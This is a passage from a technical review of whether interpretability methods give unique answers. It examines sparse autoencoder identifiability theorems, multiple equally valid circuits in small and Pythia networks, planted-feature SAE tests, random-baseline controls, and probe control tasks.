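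The result that survives depends heavily on features being rarely active. Cui and colleagues give an example with the same three vectors at strengths 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, for which the SAE with the true dictionary returns 0.3, 0 and 0. They describe this as features vanishing, but no encoder could reliably recover the original strengths, because adding the same amount to all three leaves the activation unchanged. Strengths of 0.4, 0.2 and 0, for example, give the same activation.

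Tang and colleagues' analysis requires features to be rare. They replace the true loss with one that counts only single-feature activations, and assume that each of n features is active with probability at most 1/n, so at most one is active on average. The error this introduces is at most C times the square of the average number of active features, where C is the largest squared reconstruction error. With an average of one active feature, the bound is already C, so it is informative only when the average is well below one. Researchers fit far denser codes in practice. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, keep 40 of 4,096 features active, which would make the bound 1,600·C.

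### Conditions for nearly unique codes

Nelson and colleagues require only statistical identifiability, meaning that two SAEs trained on the same distribution should learn nearly the same dictionary and codes, up to the order and sign of the features. They first prove that sharing a dictionary doesn't guarantee similar codes, because there is a dictionary for which every encoder has an alternative that reconstructs equally well with different active features.

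For k = 2, the construction can consist of d1, d2, (2, 1)/√5 and (1, 2)/√5. The activation (3, 3) equals 3·d1 + 3·d2, but it also equals the sum of the other two vectors, each multiplied by √5. The general construction confines the whole dictionary to k dimensions. With the sizes used in the paper's experiments, that would put 4,096 vectors in a 40-dimensional subspace of a 768-dimensional space, which is nothing like a useful SAE. The theorem shows that a stable dictionary can leave the codes undetermined, but not that trained SAEs have this problem. The abstract's claim that the theory shows SAEs to be highly unstable therefore goes too far.

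To exclude such dictionaries they adapt a condition from signal processing, the restricted isometry property:

(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖².

If this holds with δ below 1 for every code with up to 2k active features, D can't map two different k-feature codes to the same vector. But there are too many sets of features to check, since a dictionary of 4,096 vectors has about 10⁹⁶ subsets of size 40 alone. Their approximate version checks only sets that occur in the data. It pools the active features of two independent inputs and requires the inequality for all codes on the pooled set. In the (2, 1) example, an SAE that uses d1 and d2 on one input and d1 and d3 on another fails this check, because the pooled set contains all three vectors.

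The theorem also needs a richness assumption about which features occur together. For every feature, some two inputs must share that feature and no other, and any two features must also appear in separate inputs with no features in common. The features active on one input span a flat patch of the activation space. If both SAEs reconstruct well, each patch of the first must nearly coincide with a patch of the second. Two patches that share a single feature cross along that feature's line, so these lines must also nearly coincide across the two SAEs, which matches their features one by one. If two features always occurred together, any two patches that shared one would also share the other, so their intersection could not isolate either feature.

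Finally, the strengths within each active set must vary enough to fill out the patch. After the paper was accepted, the researchers formalised the proof in the Lean proof checker with the help of an AI model and discovered that their original version of this assumption was too weak. They replaced it, and they have verified the main argument and its error bounds in Lean. The step that derives enough variation from the new assumption has a conventional written proof but has not been checked in Lean.

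Under these conditions, the differences between the two dictionaries and between the two sets of codes shrink to zero along with the reconstruction error. But for activations of length 1 and k = 40, the theorem's constants require the reconstruction error to have a length of at most about 0.007 on every input, even in the most favourable case. The best SAE they trained on a language model had an average squared error of 0.148, which corresponds to a length of about 0.38. The theorem therefore helps explain what improves stability, but it doesn't cover any SAE in their language-model experiments.

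### What the changes achieved

Nelson and colleagues made three changes to a TopK SAE. The first allows negative strengths and keeps the k largest in absolute value, so one feature can replace a pair of opposite ones. The second penalizes departures from the isometry condition, and they call the result an identifiable SAE, or iSAE. The third replaces the single-step encoder with one that refines the code over five steps.

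They trained several copies of each version with different seeds and matched the features of each pair of copies. The table gives the average cosine between matched features and the overlap of the active sets, which is the number of features active in both SAEs divided by the number active in at least one.

| Activations | SAE | Squared error | Cosine | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, random dictionary | TopK | 0.447 | 0.606 | 0.113 |
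| | + negative strengths | 0.318 | 0.935 | 0.487 |
| | + isometry penalty (iSAE) | 0.318 | 0.933 | 0.487 |
| | + five-step encoder | 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.997 |
| Pythia-160M, a language model | TopK | 0.166 | 0.813 | 0.398 |
| | + negative strengths | 0.177 | 0.873 | 0.631 |
| | + isometry penalty (iSAE) | 0.179 | 0.858 | 0.526 |
| | + five-step encoder | 0.148 | 0.797 | 0.375 |
| DINOv2, a vision model | TopK | 0.217 | 0.836 | 0.519 |
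| | + negative strengths | 0.235 | 0.862 | 0.524 |
| | + isometry penalty (iSAE) | 0.237 | 0.846 | 0.585 |
| | + five-step encoder | 0.191 | 0.807 | 0.356 |

On synthetic data, the full set of changes nearly solves the problem. On the language model, most of the gain comes from negative strengths alone. Two ordinary SAEs have an overlap of 0.398, which means they agree on about 23 of 40 active features. Negative strengths raise this to about 31, the isometry penalty then lowers it to about 28, and the five-step encoder lowers it to below 23. On real activations, no version improves on TopK in both reconstruction and overlap, although the paper's summary gives the impression that one does.

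The isometry penalty did raise the overlap on Pythia, from 0.398 to 0.472, when a standard search algorithm chose the codes in place of the encoder. The dictionary had become easier to decode, but the SAE's own encoder didn't benefit. Nelson and colleagues suspect that the remaining instability arises because SAEs are difficult to train. More stable SAEs also weren't clearly more useful. All four versions scored between 0.906 and 0.909 on a test of how well single features recover known concepts.

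### Rare pairs and hierarchies

Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, aim to recover the true features without assuming that their number is known. They allow an activation to contain several features, as long as that number stays bounded as the data grow, whereas Cui and colleagues need activations with a single feature. But they require the features to be nearly perpendicular and to rarely occur together. Among the inputs that contain one feature, the share that also contain any given other feature must be far below 1/√n, where n is the total number of features. For n = 4,096, that means far below 1.6%.

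They prove that such data have a minimal set of features. Any other decomposition that meets the same conditions either matches this set, up to order, scale and a small error, or splits some of its features into finer ones. The theorem doesn't exclude a rival that uses d1 and d3, because those two vectors have a cosine of 0.71 and so don't meet the conditions.

Many ordinary concepts violate the limit on co-occurrence. For example, nearly every text about jazz is also about music. Let "music" point along d1 and "jazz" along d2, so that a text about jazz produces (1, 1). Both d1 + d2 and √2·d3 reproduce this point, but the first has a total strength of 2 and the second only 1.41. An SAE with a strength penalty will therefore tend to learn a "jazz music" feature along d3 and use d1 only for other music. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, proves more generally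 that in an optimal dictionary, no feature turns on only while another is active. Researchers often see broad features split in this way as they make SAEs larger. Dorrell argues that the training objective would split a hierarchy anyway, so the splitting isn't evidence that networks lack hierarchies.

The split also shows how two SAEs could be nearly identical while both lack a broad feature that the network uses. True features for "music" and "jazz" break the richness assumption, because any two inputs that share "jazz" also share "music". A dictionary with separate features for "jazz music" and "other music" can satisfy the assumption, so both SAEs could learn those features and have none for music in general.

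An SAE that limits the number of active features doesn't penalize their total strength, so with enough room it can keep both the broad and the narrow feature. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, base their theory on this kind of SAE. They assume that M true features, at most K of them active at once, reproduce every representation exactly, that the dictionary is well-conditioned in the restricted-isometry sense, and that the inputs cover every combination of K features. They prove that no other well-conditioned, exact dictionary can have a limit below K active features. Such a dictionary needs at least 2K active features on some input if it has fewer than M features, and more than K if it has exactly M.

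Real SAEs are neither exact nor large enough, so the second theorem is more relevant. It shows that an undersized dictionary with close to the lowest possible error still recovers the most common features. A feature is common enough if its frequency exceeds a constant times the combined frequency of all the features that don't fit in the dictionary. A version of the theorem for hierarchies guarantees less. For example, we can write d1 + d2 as 2·d1 + (d2 − d1), which has the same two features active on the same texts but a different direction for "jazz". The data then determine when the "jazz" feature is active, but not the direction a researcher would use as a steering vector.

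Peng and colleagues tested the theory on two text-embedding models, which turn a text into a single vector, using SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features. About 70% of the directions in an SAE with 4,096 features had a match, with a cosine of at least 0.7, in each of the five larger SAEs. Between 26% and 59% of directions matched across SAEs trained on different datasets, compared with at most 15% for principal components, the directions along which the data vary most. These results are evidence that SAE features are not mostly accidents of size or data, but a bias shared by all the SAEs would also produce this consistency. The theorem doesn't predict the 70% match rate. If a feature's frequency falls with the square of its rank, the theorem guarantees only that the number of recovered features grows at least as fast as the square root of the dictionary size.

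Their third test comes closer to structural identifiability because it uses known categories: places, biological species and the first letters of words. SAEs of the two largest sizes recovered these categories best at every level of the hierarchies. For the prefix "a", recovery of the broad feature fell and then rose as the SAEs grew, as the theory predicts. The dip disappeared when the smaller SAEs could use as many active features as the largest, which suggests that too tight a limit on active features caused the splitting.

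### Which conditions can be checked

Nobody can directly test whether a language model's true features are as rare as Cui and colleagues require, or co-occur as little as Chen and colleagues require, because the true features are unknown. Researchers can measure rarity and co-occurrence on learned features instead, though training may have altered both. In learned features, co-occurrence looks like a serious obstacle. Peng and colleagues found 114,762 pairs of broad and narrow features, including "Music" and "Jazz", in their largest SAE for one of the embedding models. If a narrow feature nearly always appears with its broad one, the co-occurrence rate is close to 1, while 1/√n for that SAE is about 0.003.

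The conditions in Nelson and colleagues' theorem are easier to check because they concern the trained SAEs. To check richness, one can search the recorded active sets for suitable pairs of inputs, although a failed search might only mean that the sample was too small. The average reconstruction error is easy to compute, but the theorem requires a bound on the error for every input.

The isometry estimate also needs care, because it is an average and the theorem depends on the worst direction. They take the 80 features with the largest strengths on an input, before the cut to 40, and average the squared distortion over 80 independent directions of the code. On Pythia this average was 0.183 for TopK and 0.114 for iSAE, and random vectors would give about 0.10. A single direction that D maps to zero, as in the (2, 1) example, adds only 1/80, or 0.0125, to the average. Computing the smallest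 singular value for each set would be a better check, and it takes little computation for 80 vectors.

Dorrell's conditions for an optimal dictionary can also be checked on a trained SAE. Under one of them, two features with similar directions are unstable if they are never both inactive on the same input. Real SAEs met the conditions on their training data and increasingly failed them as the test data became less similar to it. Meeting them shows only that the dictionary is close to a local optimum for its training data. The failures on other data mean that a different dictionary would fit those activations better, even though the same network produced them.

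## Small test cases where every answer can be checked

Researchers don't know the true features of a language model, but they can study cases small or artificial enough to check the answers. They can list every possible explanation of a tiny network and count how many pass the usual tests. They can also build data from features they chose and see whether a method finds them.

### Every explanation of one tiny network

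XOR is a function of two inputs, each 0 or 1, that returns 1 when exactly one of them is 1. Méloux and colleagues trained a very small network to compute it. The network has few units and only four possible inputs, so a computer can check every candidate explanation.

They ran four searches. The first went through the possible circuits and found 85 that gave the right output on every input. The second looked for every way to interpret each circuit's units as logic gates, such as AND and OR. The circuits had an average of 535.8 valid interpretations each, which makes about 45,500 combinations of a circuit and an interpretation.

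The other two searches started from the algorithm. One looked for XOR algorithms that the network's activations could match, and the other looked for places in the network where each algorithm could sit. With only two candidate algorithms, Méloux and colleagues found 159 mappings that were both perfect (an IIA of 1) and minimal (no unnecessary units). Every search therefore returned several answers, all with perfect scores on the tests that researchers normally use.

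A hand-built example shows how one circuit can have several interpretations. Call the inputs a and b, and take these four hidden units:

| a, b | h1 = ReLU(a − b) | h2 = ReLU(b − a) | h3 = ReLU(a + b) | h4 = ReLU(a + b − 1) | h1 + h2 | h3 − 2·h4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

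The sum h1 + h2 is XOR. We can read h1 as "a and not b", h2 as "b and not a", and the output as OR. But we could also label the output gate XOR, because OR and XOR differ only when both inputs are 1, and h1 and h2 are never both 1. A high activation in each hidden unit can also stand for either 1 or 0, which gives four choices. Each choice leaves one combination of inputs that the output gate never receives, so two gates fit each choice and the circuit has eight interpretations.

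### Why the sparsest explanation is not enough

An obvious response is to prefer the simplest explanation. Méloux and colleagues found that choosing the sparsest one still didn't leave a single answer.

For example, suppose a network contains the same four units and outputs 1 when h1 + h2 + h3 − 2·h4 is above 0.5. The network still computes XOR if we keep only h1 and h2, or only h3 and h4. Each of these circuits has six connections, and no circuit with fewer connections works, so they tie for sparsest. But they implement different algorithms. The first detects each of the two cases in which exactly one input is on, while the second detects that at least one input is on and cancels the case where both are.

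As in the earlier example with A and B, picking one circuit would leave out the other, which the network also uses. Even a unique sparsest circuit would need an interpretation, and counting connections doesn't help choose between OR and XOR as a label for the output gate.

### Does the problem go away in larger networks?

These networks are far smaller than any that people use, and a large network that has to do many things might have fewer valid explanations. Méloux and colleagues themselves found support for this objection when they trained a network on several tasks together and the number of valid explanations fell.

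The paper's other results show that size alone doesn't remove the ambiguity and may well increase it. As the width of the hidden layers grew from 2 to 5, one median count of valid explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 and another rose from 8 to 3,700. The researchers also searched part of a network that classifies handwritten digits and found 3,209 valid circuits there. The ambiguity probably depends on how much spare capacity a network has for the tasks it learns, and large language models have a lot of capacity but also learn many tasks.

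*Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis* (2026) varied these factors separately in small networks trained on Boolean tasks. Larger hidden layers again produced many more equivalent circuits. Simpler tasks did too, although networks trained on them relied on a single causal pathway. Presumably many of these circuits contained that pathway plus parts that made no difference, which would be a milder problem than having rival mechanisms. Training methods that encourage sparsity were only weakly associated with uniqueness, so changing how networks are trained doesn't seem to be an easy solution.

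There is also direct evidence from language models, although researchers can't list every circuit in them. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) reports circuits that perform well on common benchmark tasks but share very little structure. One subnetwork it describes has only three connections, none of them individually indispensable. The paper attributes these findings to superposition, the idea that networks store more features than they have dimensions by letting the features overlap. It argues that, under mild assumptions, superposition naturally gives rise to circuits that share little structure.

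Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, studied five Pythia models, which are language models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The models had to continue a repeated sequence, for example by predicting D after "A B C D … A B C". The researchers kept the task fixed and varied only how common the tokens were in the models' training data, using four frequency bands and one mixed condition. To find circuits, they used a standard search algorithm that repeatedly removes the connections that matter least to the output. They ran it three times for each model in each condition, which gave 75 circuits.

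The circuits for different bands had different connections, and those for rare tokens were larger. But connections found in only one band also improved performance on the others. In every model above 70 million parameters, a core of connections shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Repeated searches within a single band also returned different circuits, so different circuit diagrams alone don't establish that the model has separate mechanisms for rare and common words. Makou and colleagues call the appearance of separate mechanisms "phantom specialization". They found the same pattern in a smaller experiment on subject–verb agreement.

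A negative result like this could mean that the tests are too weak to detect separate mechanisms. To check, Makou and colleagues trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on a task with two rules. The models had to copy a token from the prompt when given one cue, and ignore the prompt and answer from memorised pairs when given another. The researchers disabled components directly and confirmed that six of the trained models used different groups of components for the two rules. Their method then correctly found that the circuits for the two rules differed in both structure and function. In the Pythia models, the test for specialization had an 80% chance of detecting an accuracy advantage of 0.013 to 0.026, depending on the model, so it could have missed smaller advantages. It also couldn't detect specialization within a component or between positions in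 the text.

The measured accuracy of a circuit also depended on how it was tested. Many studies keep every outgoing connection of any component in a circuit, including connections that the search had removed. This raised measured accuracy by as much as 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected connections, so a circuit's high score can come partly from connections that aren't in it.

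These studies extend the finding of multiple circuits to real language models, but the 75 circuits in the Pythia models are only a sample, whereas the list of explanations for the XOR network was complete. The 75 circuits appear to be different selections of connections for the same computation, so it is risky to say which connections carry out the task, though less so to say what the computation is.

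### Planting 3,200 features

Researchers can test a sparse autoencoder by generating artificial activations from known features and comparing the dictionary it learns with those features. They can't list every possible explanation, because the dictionary vectors can point in any direction.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, drew 3,200 random unit vectors in 100 dimensions to serve as the true features. Each artificial activation was the sum of the active features, each multiplied by a random strength close to 1. On average 20 features were active at a time, and each switched on independently of the others. The researchers gave every SAE a dictionary of 3,200 vectors and a target of 20 active features, matching the true values, which nobody knows for a real model.

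Fit quality was measured by explained variance, which is 0 if the reconstruction is no better than always predicting the average activation and 1 if it is perfect. Recovery of each true feature was measured by its highest cosine similarity with any dictionary vector.

The tests covered TopK and three other types of SAE. BatchTopK fixes only the average number of active features over a batch, so some activations can use more features than others. JumpReLU learns a threshold for each feature, and Matryoshka trains a series of nested dictionaries, from small to large.

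In the more realistic version of the data, the most common features were active in about 6% of samples and the rarest in about 3 per million. All four SAEs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the true features and the other three only 7% to 9%. Almost all the features those three recovered were among the most frequent. Reconstruction error hardly depends on rare features, so an SAE can miss thousands of them and still fit fairly well.

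When every feature was equally frequent, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. The other three did even worse than before. BatchTopK, for instance, found only 3 of the 3,200 features with a cosine above 0.8. Yet all three still explained roughly 70% of the variance. Korznikov and colleagues attribute TopK's success to its strict limit on each activation, which allows fewer alternative representations.

The equal-frequency data contained enough information to find nearly every feature, since TopK did so with the same type of data as the other SAEs. The classical condition for unique sparse codes also supports this. Any 100 random vectors in 100 dimensions are linearly independent, so the spark is 101. With the true dictionary, therefore, no activation can have two exact codes of 50 features or fewer.

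The activations contained no noise, so the true features with the right strengths would have explained 100% of the variance. The three failing SAEs fell well short of that. In the probe on two equal activations, by contrast, the rival fits were all perfect. The SAE experiment is strong evidence against treating 71% explained variance as a sign that an SAE has found the right features, but it provides no evidence that a perfect fit would be equally misleading.

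Korznikov and colleagues acknowledge that real features are correlated, and they argue that a more realistic test would only be harder. It may not be, because their test has unusually many active features for its number of dimensions. Suppose an encoder scored each feature by its dot product with the activation. With 20 active features of strength 1 in 100 dimensions, the scores of inactive features would have a standard deviation of about √(20/100) = 0.45. Around 40 inactive features would then score above 1, the average score of an active feature. The SAEs they trained on a real model had 73,728 features, with 160 active, in 2,304 dimensions. If the model's true features were random vectors with the same counts and dimensions, the standard deviation would be 0.26, and only about 5 inactive features would score above 1. Trained encoders can do better than plain dot products, but active features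 would still be easier to tell from inactive ones in the second case.

They also ran the four SAEs on SynthSAEBench, an artificial dataset with more structured correlations. The table gives the results with 20 active features. Recovery is each true feature's highest cosine similarity with any learned feature, averaged over the true features.

| SAE | Explained variance | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.897 | 0.644 |
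| JumpReLU | 0.844 | 0.441 |
| BatchTopK | 0.799 | 0.322 |
| Matryoshka | 0.773 | 0.309 |

TopK did best again. But on these data, explained variance ranked the four SAE types correctly, so it was useful for comparing them, although its absolute level was misleading. With 100 active features, for example, BatchTopK explained 89% of the variance with an average cosine of only 0.489.

### Real models and partly random SAEs

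With a real language model, there are no true features to compare against, so Korznikov and colleagues tested whether the usual scores at least differ between a normal SAE and one that was unable to learn properly. In this null control, part of the SAE is random, while the language model is trained as usual.

Three versions of the SAE are limited in what they can learn. In the first, the dictionary vectors are random and fixed, but the encoder, which decides when each feature is active, can learn. In the second, called soft-frozen, each dictionary vector can move but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. In the third, the encoder's weights stay random, so the SAE can learn only the dictionary and the thresholds at which features switch on.

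The researchers trained these and ordinary SAEs on 500 million tokens of text, using activations from Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, two openly available language models. They then compared the SAEs on explained variance, interpretability, probing and causal editing. For interpretability, one copy of a language model described a feature from the texts that activated it most strongly, and another copy used the description to predict which of 100 new texts would activate it. For probing, they trained a linear probe to predict a concept, such as the sentiment of a review, from the single most relevant feature or from the best five. For causal editing, they swapped feature values between inputs to change one fact about a subject without changing others, for example to make the model place Paris in Japan but still say that people there speak French.

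These are the results for BatchTopK SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma, averaged over three seeds:

| SAE | Explained variance | Probing, one feature | Probing, five features | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen dictionary | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen dictionary | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

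The fully trained SAE scored 0.90 on interpretability and the soft-frozen one 0.88, where guessing would give 0.5. TopK, which did best on artificial data, had no special advantage over its own restricted versions on real activations. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that its earlier success was an artefact of the simplified data. But the scores on real activations don't measure how many true features an SAE has found, so TopK could still be recovering more of them.

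The paper's summary says that the baselines match fully trained SAEs. This somewhat overstates their performance, because it takes the best baseline for each test. The frozen dictionary comes close to the trained one on single-feature probing but falls far behind on editing, while the soft-frozen dictionary matches the trained one on editing but not on probing. Across the layers, models and types of SAE in the main comparison, the fully trained version was significantly better in 30 of 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for single-feature probing and 20 of 30 for editing, so training does improve the scores. The more serious problem is that the gaps are often small, and a researcher who saw only a score of 0.69 would have no reason to suspect that it came from a random dictionary.

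The strength of this evidence against SAEs also depends on what each version can still learn. Interpretability and probing scores depend on when features are active, which the encoder determines, and two of the three versions have a fully trainable encoder. The version with a frozen encoder is therefore the relevant control for those tests. It did noticeably worse on interpretability, with only about 30% of its features scoring above 0.7, though that is still surprisingly many for random activation patterns.

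The soft-frozen dictionary is also less random than it sounds. A vector with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can have a cosine of 0.6 with any direction perpendicular to that point, and in 2,304 dimensions a random vector is almost perpendicular to any given feature. The paper correctly calculates that a soft-frozen vector has practically no chance of coming within a cosine of 0.8 of an arbitrary true feature, but 0.6 is enough to have a substantial effect in the right direction. A stricter version of the test, with a minimum cosine of 0.95, is more convincing. It limits the vectors to a cosine of about 0.31 with a perpendicular feature, and the editing score was still 0.681, compared with 0.720 for the fully trained SAE.

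The editing results from other layers are less informative than they look, because the baselines kept up with the trained SAEs only where neither had much effect. The score averages how often the target fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same, so an edit that does nothing would score about 0.5. On layer 19 of Gemma and layer 16 of Llama, the fully trained SAEs scored between 0.51 and 0.53, and nearly all the baselines scored between 0.48 and 0.52. One baseline on Llama had failed entirely, with an explained variance of zero and probing at chance, and it still scored 0.485.

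Korznikov and colleagues present this as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not as a verdict on SAEs. They recommend training the three baselines alongside any new type of SAE and reporting the gap on each test separately, which seems a sensible minimum.

### Sentences with four known concepts

A third design uses real networks and text whose concepts are known in advance. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) generated 382,459 training sentences and 1,007 test sentences from a grammar that labels each one for four concepts: voice (active or passive), tense (present or past), sentiment (positive, neutral or negative) and domain (news, science, fantasy or other). A typical sentence, "The question was answered when the family announced the event", is labeled passive, past, neutral and "other".

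The grammar also let the researchers control how often concepts appeared together. They made positive sentiment and the science domain correlate in the training data at levels from 0 to 1, then tested on sentences in which all the concepts were independent. A method that confused the two concepts in training would do worse on the test as the correlation increased.

One study trained several types of sparse autoencoder (SAE) and a set of linear probes on activations from Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. One type, the sparse shift autoencoder (SSAE), learns from the differences between pairs of activations and can provably identify concepts under certain assumptions. The study scored each method by finding the feature that correlated most strongly with each concept and averaging these correlations.

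Probes, which learn from the labels, scored about the same up to a correlation of 0.5 and then declined, but they did clearly better than SAEs until the correlation reached about 0.9. SSAEs were at or near the top among the unsupervised methods, and their average score stayed level even at a correlation of 1. When two concepts always occur together, the data alone can't separate them, so any method that succeeds must rely on its assumptions. SAEs that other researchers had trained on large collections of ordinary text did about as well as the best SAEs trained on the artificial sentences.

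In more detailed measurements, simple classifiers could recover all the concepts almost perfectly from the SAE features, and most features were informative about only one concept. But the SAEs spread each concept over many features instead of giving it one of its own, and a probe generally needed about ten of them to reach its full accuracy.

Mueller and colleagues then tested whether that separation carried over to steering. They took the feature that correlated most with a concept, set it to five times its highest activation in the training data, and used probes on the model's last layer to measure the effect on every concept. A feature's selectivity is the size of its effect on the intended concept divided by the total size of its effects on all unrelated concepts. A concept's independence is the size of its own feature's effect on it divided by the total size of the effects on it from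 the features for unrelated concepts. The table gives the average scores at two levels of correlation.

| SAE | Correlation in training | Pythia: independence | Pythia: selectivity | Gemma: independence | Gemma: selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU (standard) | 0.1 | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.23 | 0.29 |
| TopK | 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.84 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| | 0.9 | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.67 |
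| SSAE | 0.1 | 0.42 | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| | 0.9 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.36 |

A selectivity of 0.25 means that the side effects, summed over seven to nine unrelated values, are four times as large as the intended effect. A feature that affected every unrelated value as much as its target would score between 0.11 and 0.14, and every type of SAE scored higher than that. Some individual concepts scored above 1, but on average no type came close to changing only one concept. Higher correlation in the training data didn't consistently lower selectivity, so it can't be the main cause of the side effects.

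Interference between features doesn't cause the side effects either. When the researchers steered two features together, the effect was almost exactly the sum of the separate effects, with an R² between 0.98 and 1.00. So one feature can affect several concepts without interacting with any other feature, and two mechanisms that operate in separate parts of the activation space can still influence the same outputs.

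The SAEs may not be the only cause of these results, for two reasons. Steering at five times the highest observed activation may put the network into states that no real text produces. More fundamentally, the researchers know the sentences' labels but not how the network represents them. Pythia may connect science with positive sentiment, in which case a correctly identified "science" feature would shift both. The test can show that the features don't control these concepts separately, but not whether the SAE or the network is responsible.

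### What carries over to large models

A small test case can refute a general claim. One XOR network with 85 circuits that all score perfectly on a circuit test disproves the claim that a perfect score identifies the circuit. Anyone who relies on such a score in a large model therefore needs a reason to think that the large model differs from the small one, such as the many tasks it has to learn.

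The 7% to 9% recovery rate can't be used to estimate what share of Gemma's features SAEs find, because it depends on how many features there are, how often they occur and how crowded they are, and none of these is known for Gemma. High recovery on one dataset also doesn't guarantee high recovery on another. TopK recovered 99.9% of the planted features in one dataset and 43% in another that differed only in how often the features occurred.

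Tests with planted features also assume that activations are sums of fixed directions. If a language model represents some concepts in another way, an SAE could pass every such test and still misdescribe those concepts. Real networks with planted mechanisms, like the small transformers with two rules, avoid part of this problem because the network learns its own representation. But the researchers still had to choose the rules, and they confirmed the answer by disabling components, which is less conclusive when other components can take over for the disabled ones.

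Researchers can list every possible explanation only for tiny networks, because a network with just 40 connections already has about a trillion subsets of connections. In a large model, they can prove that an explanation isn't unique by finding a second one that works as well, but failing to find one is only weak evidence that the explanation is unique.

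## Control tests with random networks and random labels

If an analysis gives the same result in a null control, where the structure is known to be absent, that result isn't evidence for the structure. Suppose a probe scores above 80% on nine in ten networks that have learned a concept, but also on eight in ten untrained networks. A score above 80% multiplies the odds that a network has learned the concept by only 0.9/0.8, or about 1.1. If only one untrained network in a hundred scored that high, the factor would be 90.

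Researchers can randomise the labels, the network's weights or, as with the partly frozen SAEs in the previous section, the fitted model itself.

### A random label for every word

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, pointed out that if activations retain everything in the input, a flexible enough probe with enough data can learn any task from them. A probe may therefore be accurate because it learned the task during its own training, even if the model had not learned it. They studied part-of-speech tagging, which assigns each word one of 45 tags, such as singular noun.

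Their control task gives every distinct word a random tag, drawn in about the same proportions as the real ones, and keeps it wherever the word appears. No rule of grammar predicts these tags, so the probe has to recognise each word and memorise its tag. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones. These are the results, in percent, for the first layer of ELMo, an early language model:

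| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

All three probes are almost equally accurate on the real tags, but the widest can memorise nearly any assignment of tags to words. Dropout, then the most popular way to constrain probes, didn't reliably reduce this memorisation.

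Hewitt and Liang also ran an untrained network on top of ELMo's word vectors. A linear probe scored 96.3% on it and 96.6% on ELMo's second layer, so accuracy alone would suggest that the second layer had learned almost nothing about parts of speech. With random tags, the probe scored about 76% on the untrained network and 65% on the second layer. They conclude that word identity is harder to read from the second layer, so a probe there must rely on something the network learned. This is plausible, although the scores don't show directly which information the probe used.

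### Objections and later practice

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that real and random tags differ in more than their meaning. The word "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but has only one tag in the control task. The best model for the control task therefore only memorises each word's tag, so it would be a poor model of grammar.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that only the probe can learn random tags. Its prompting method scored 74.5% on them, only 19.8 points below its score on real tags. That gap, the method's selectivity, would rank it worst in the comparison, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. Random tags depend on word identity, which activations encode, so some success on a control task can come from the network.

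One alternative is to measure how many bits it takes to send the labels to someone who already has the activations, counting the probe's complexity in the message. Memorising the labels makes the message long. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) reports that this measure doesn't require tuning the probe for selectivity.

Selectivity is still in common use. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, used it to track 12 concepts through the training of two Pythia models. They also measured how strongly the gradients of the training loss concentrate in the directions a probe uses, then subtracted the same measurement for a probe trained on random labels. The first 32 training steps, when the network was still almost random, served as a second null control. In the larger model, the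 difference was positive in 59% of measurements from those steps and in 90% from step 64 onward.

A control should also match the shortcut researchers are worried about. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) recorded activations while a model reasoned in writing, then trained a probe to predict whether copying an activation into a run without written reasoning would produce the right answer. An activation's position might predict this, for instance if later activations carry more of the solution. They therefore based their control labels on position and, in a further test, shuffled the real labels among activations at the same position.

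### A randomly initialised BERT

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gave BERT, another early language model, random weights, ran 300 sentences from IMDb film reviews through it and averaged each sentence's activations over its tokens. Several principal components correlated with the sentiment of the review at p < 0.05, and a simple probe predicted sentiment better than chance on sentences it was not trained on.

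The correlations and the probe's accuracy probably have different causes. The researchers deliberately left the p-values uncorrected, so about one component in 20 would pass even if none were related to sentiment. The lack of correction also produced the apparent activity in the dead fish, but it doesn't explain why the probe worked on new sentences. Unlike the fish, the random network had access to its input. Random BERT starts by giving each token its own random vector, and in hundreds of dimensions such vectors are nearly perpendicular. Their average therefore roughly records how often each word appears in the sentence, and words like "wonderful" and "terrible" predict sentiment.

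The paper proposes a test that compares the trained network with random ones instead of with guessing. The researcher applies the same method to B networks with the same architecture and random weights, and computes

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high as the trained one) / (B + 1).

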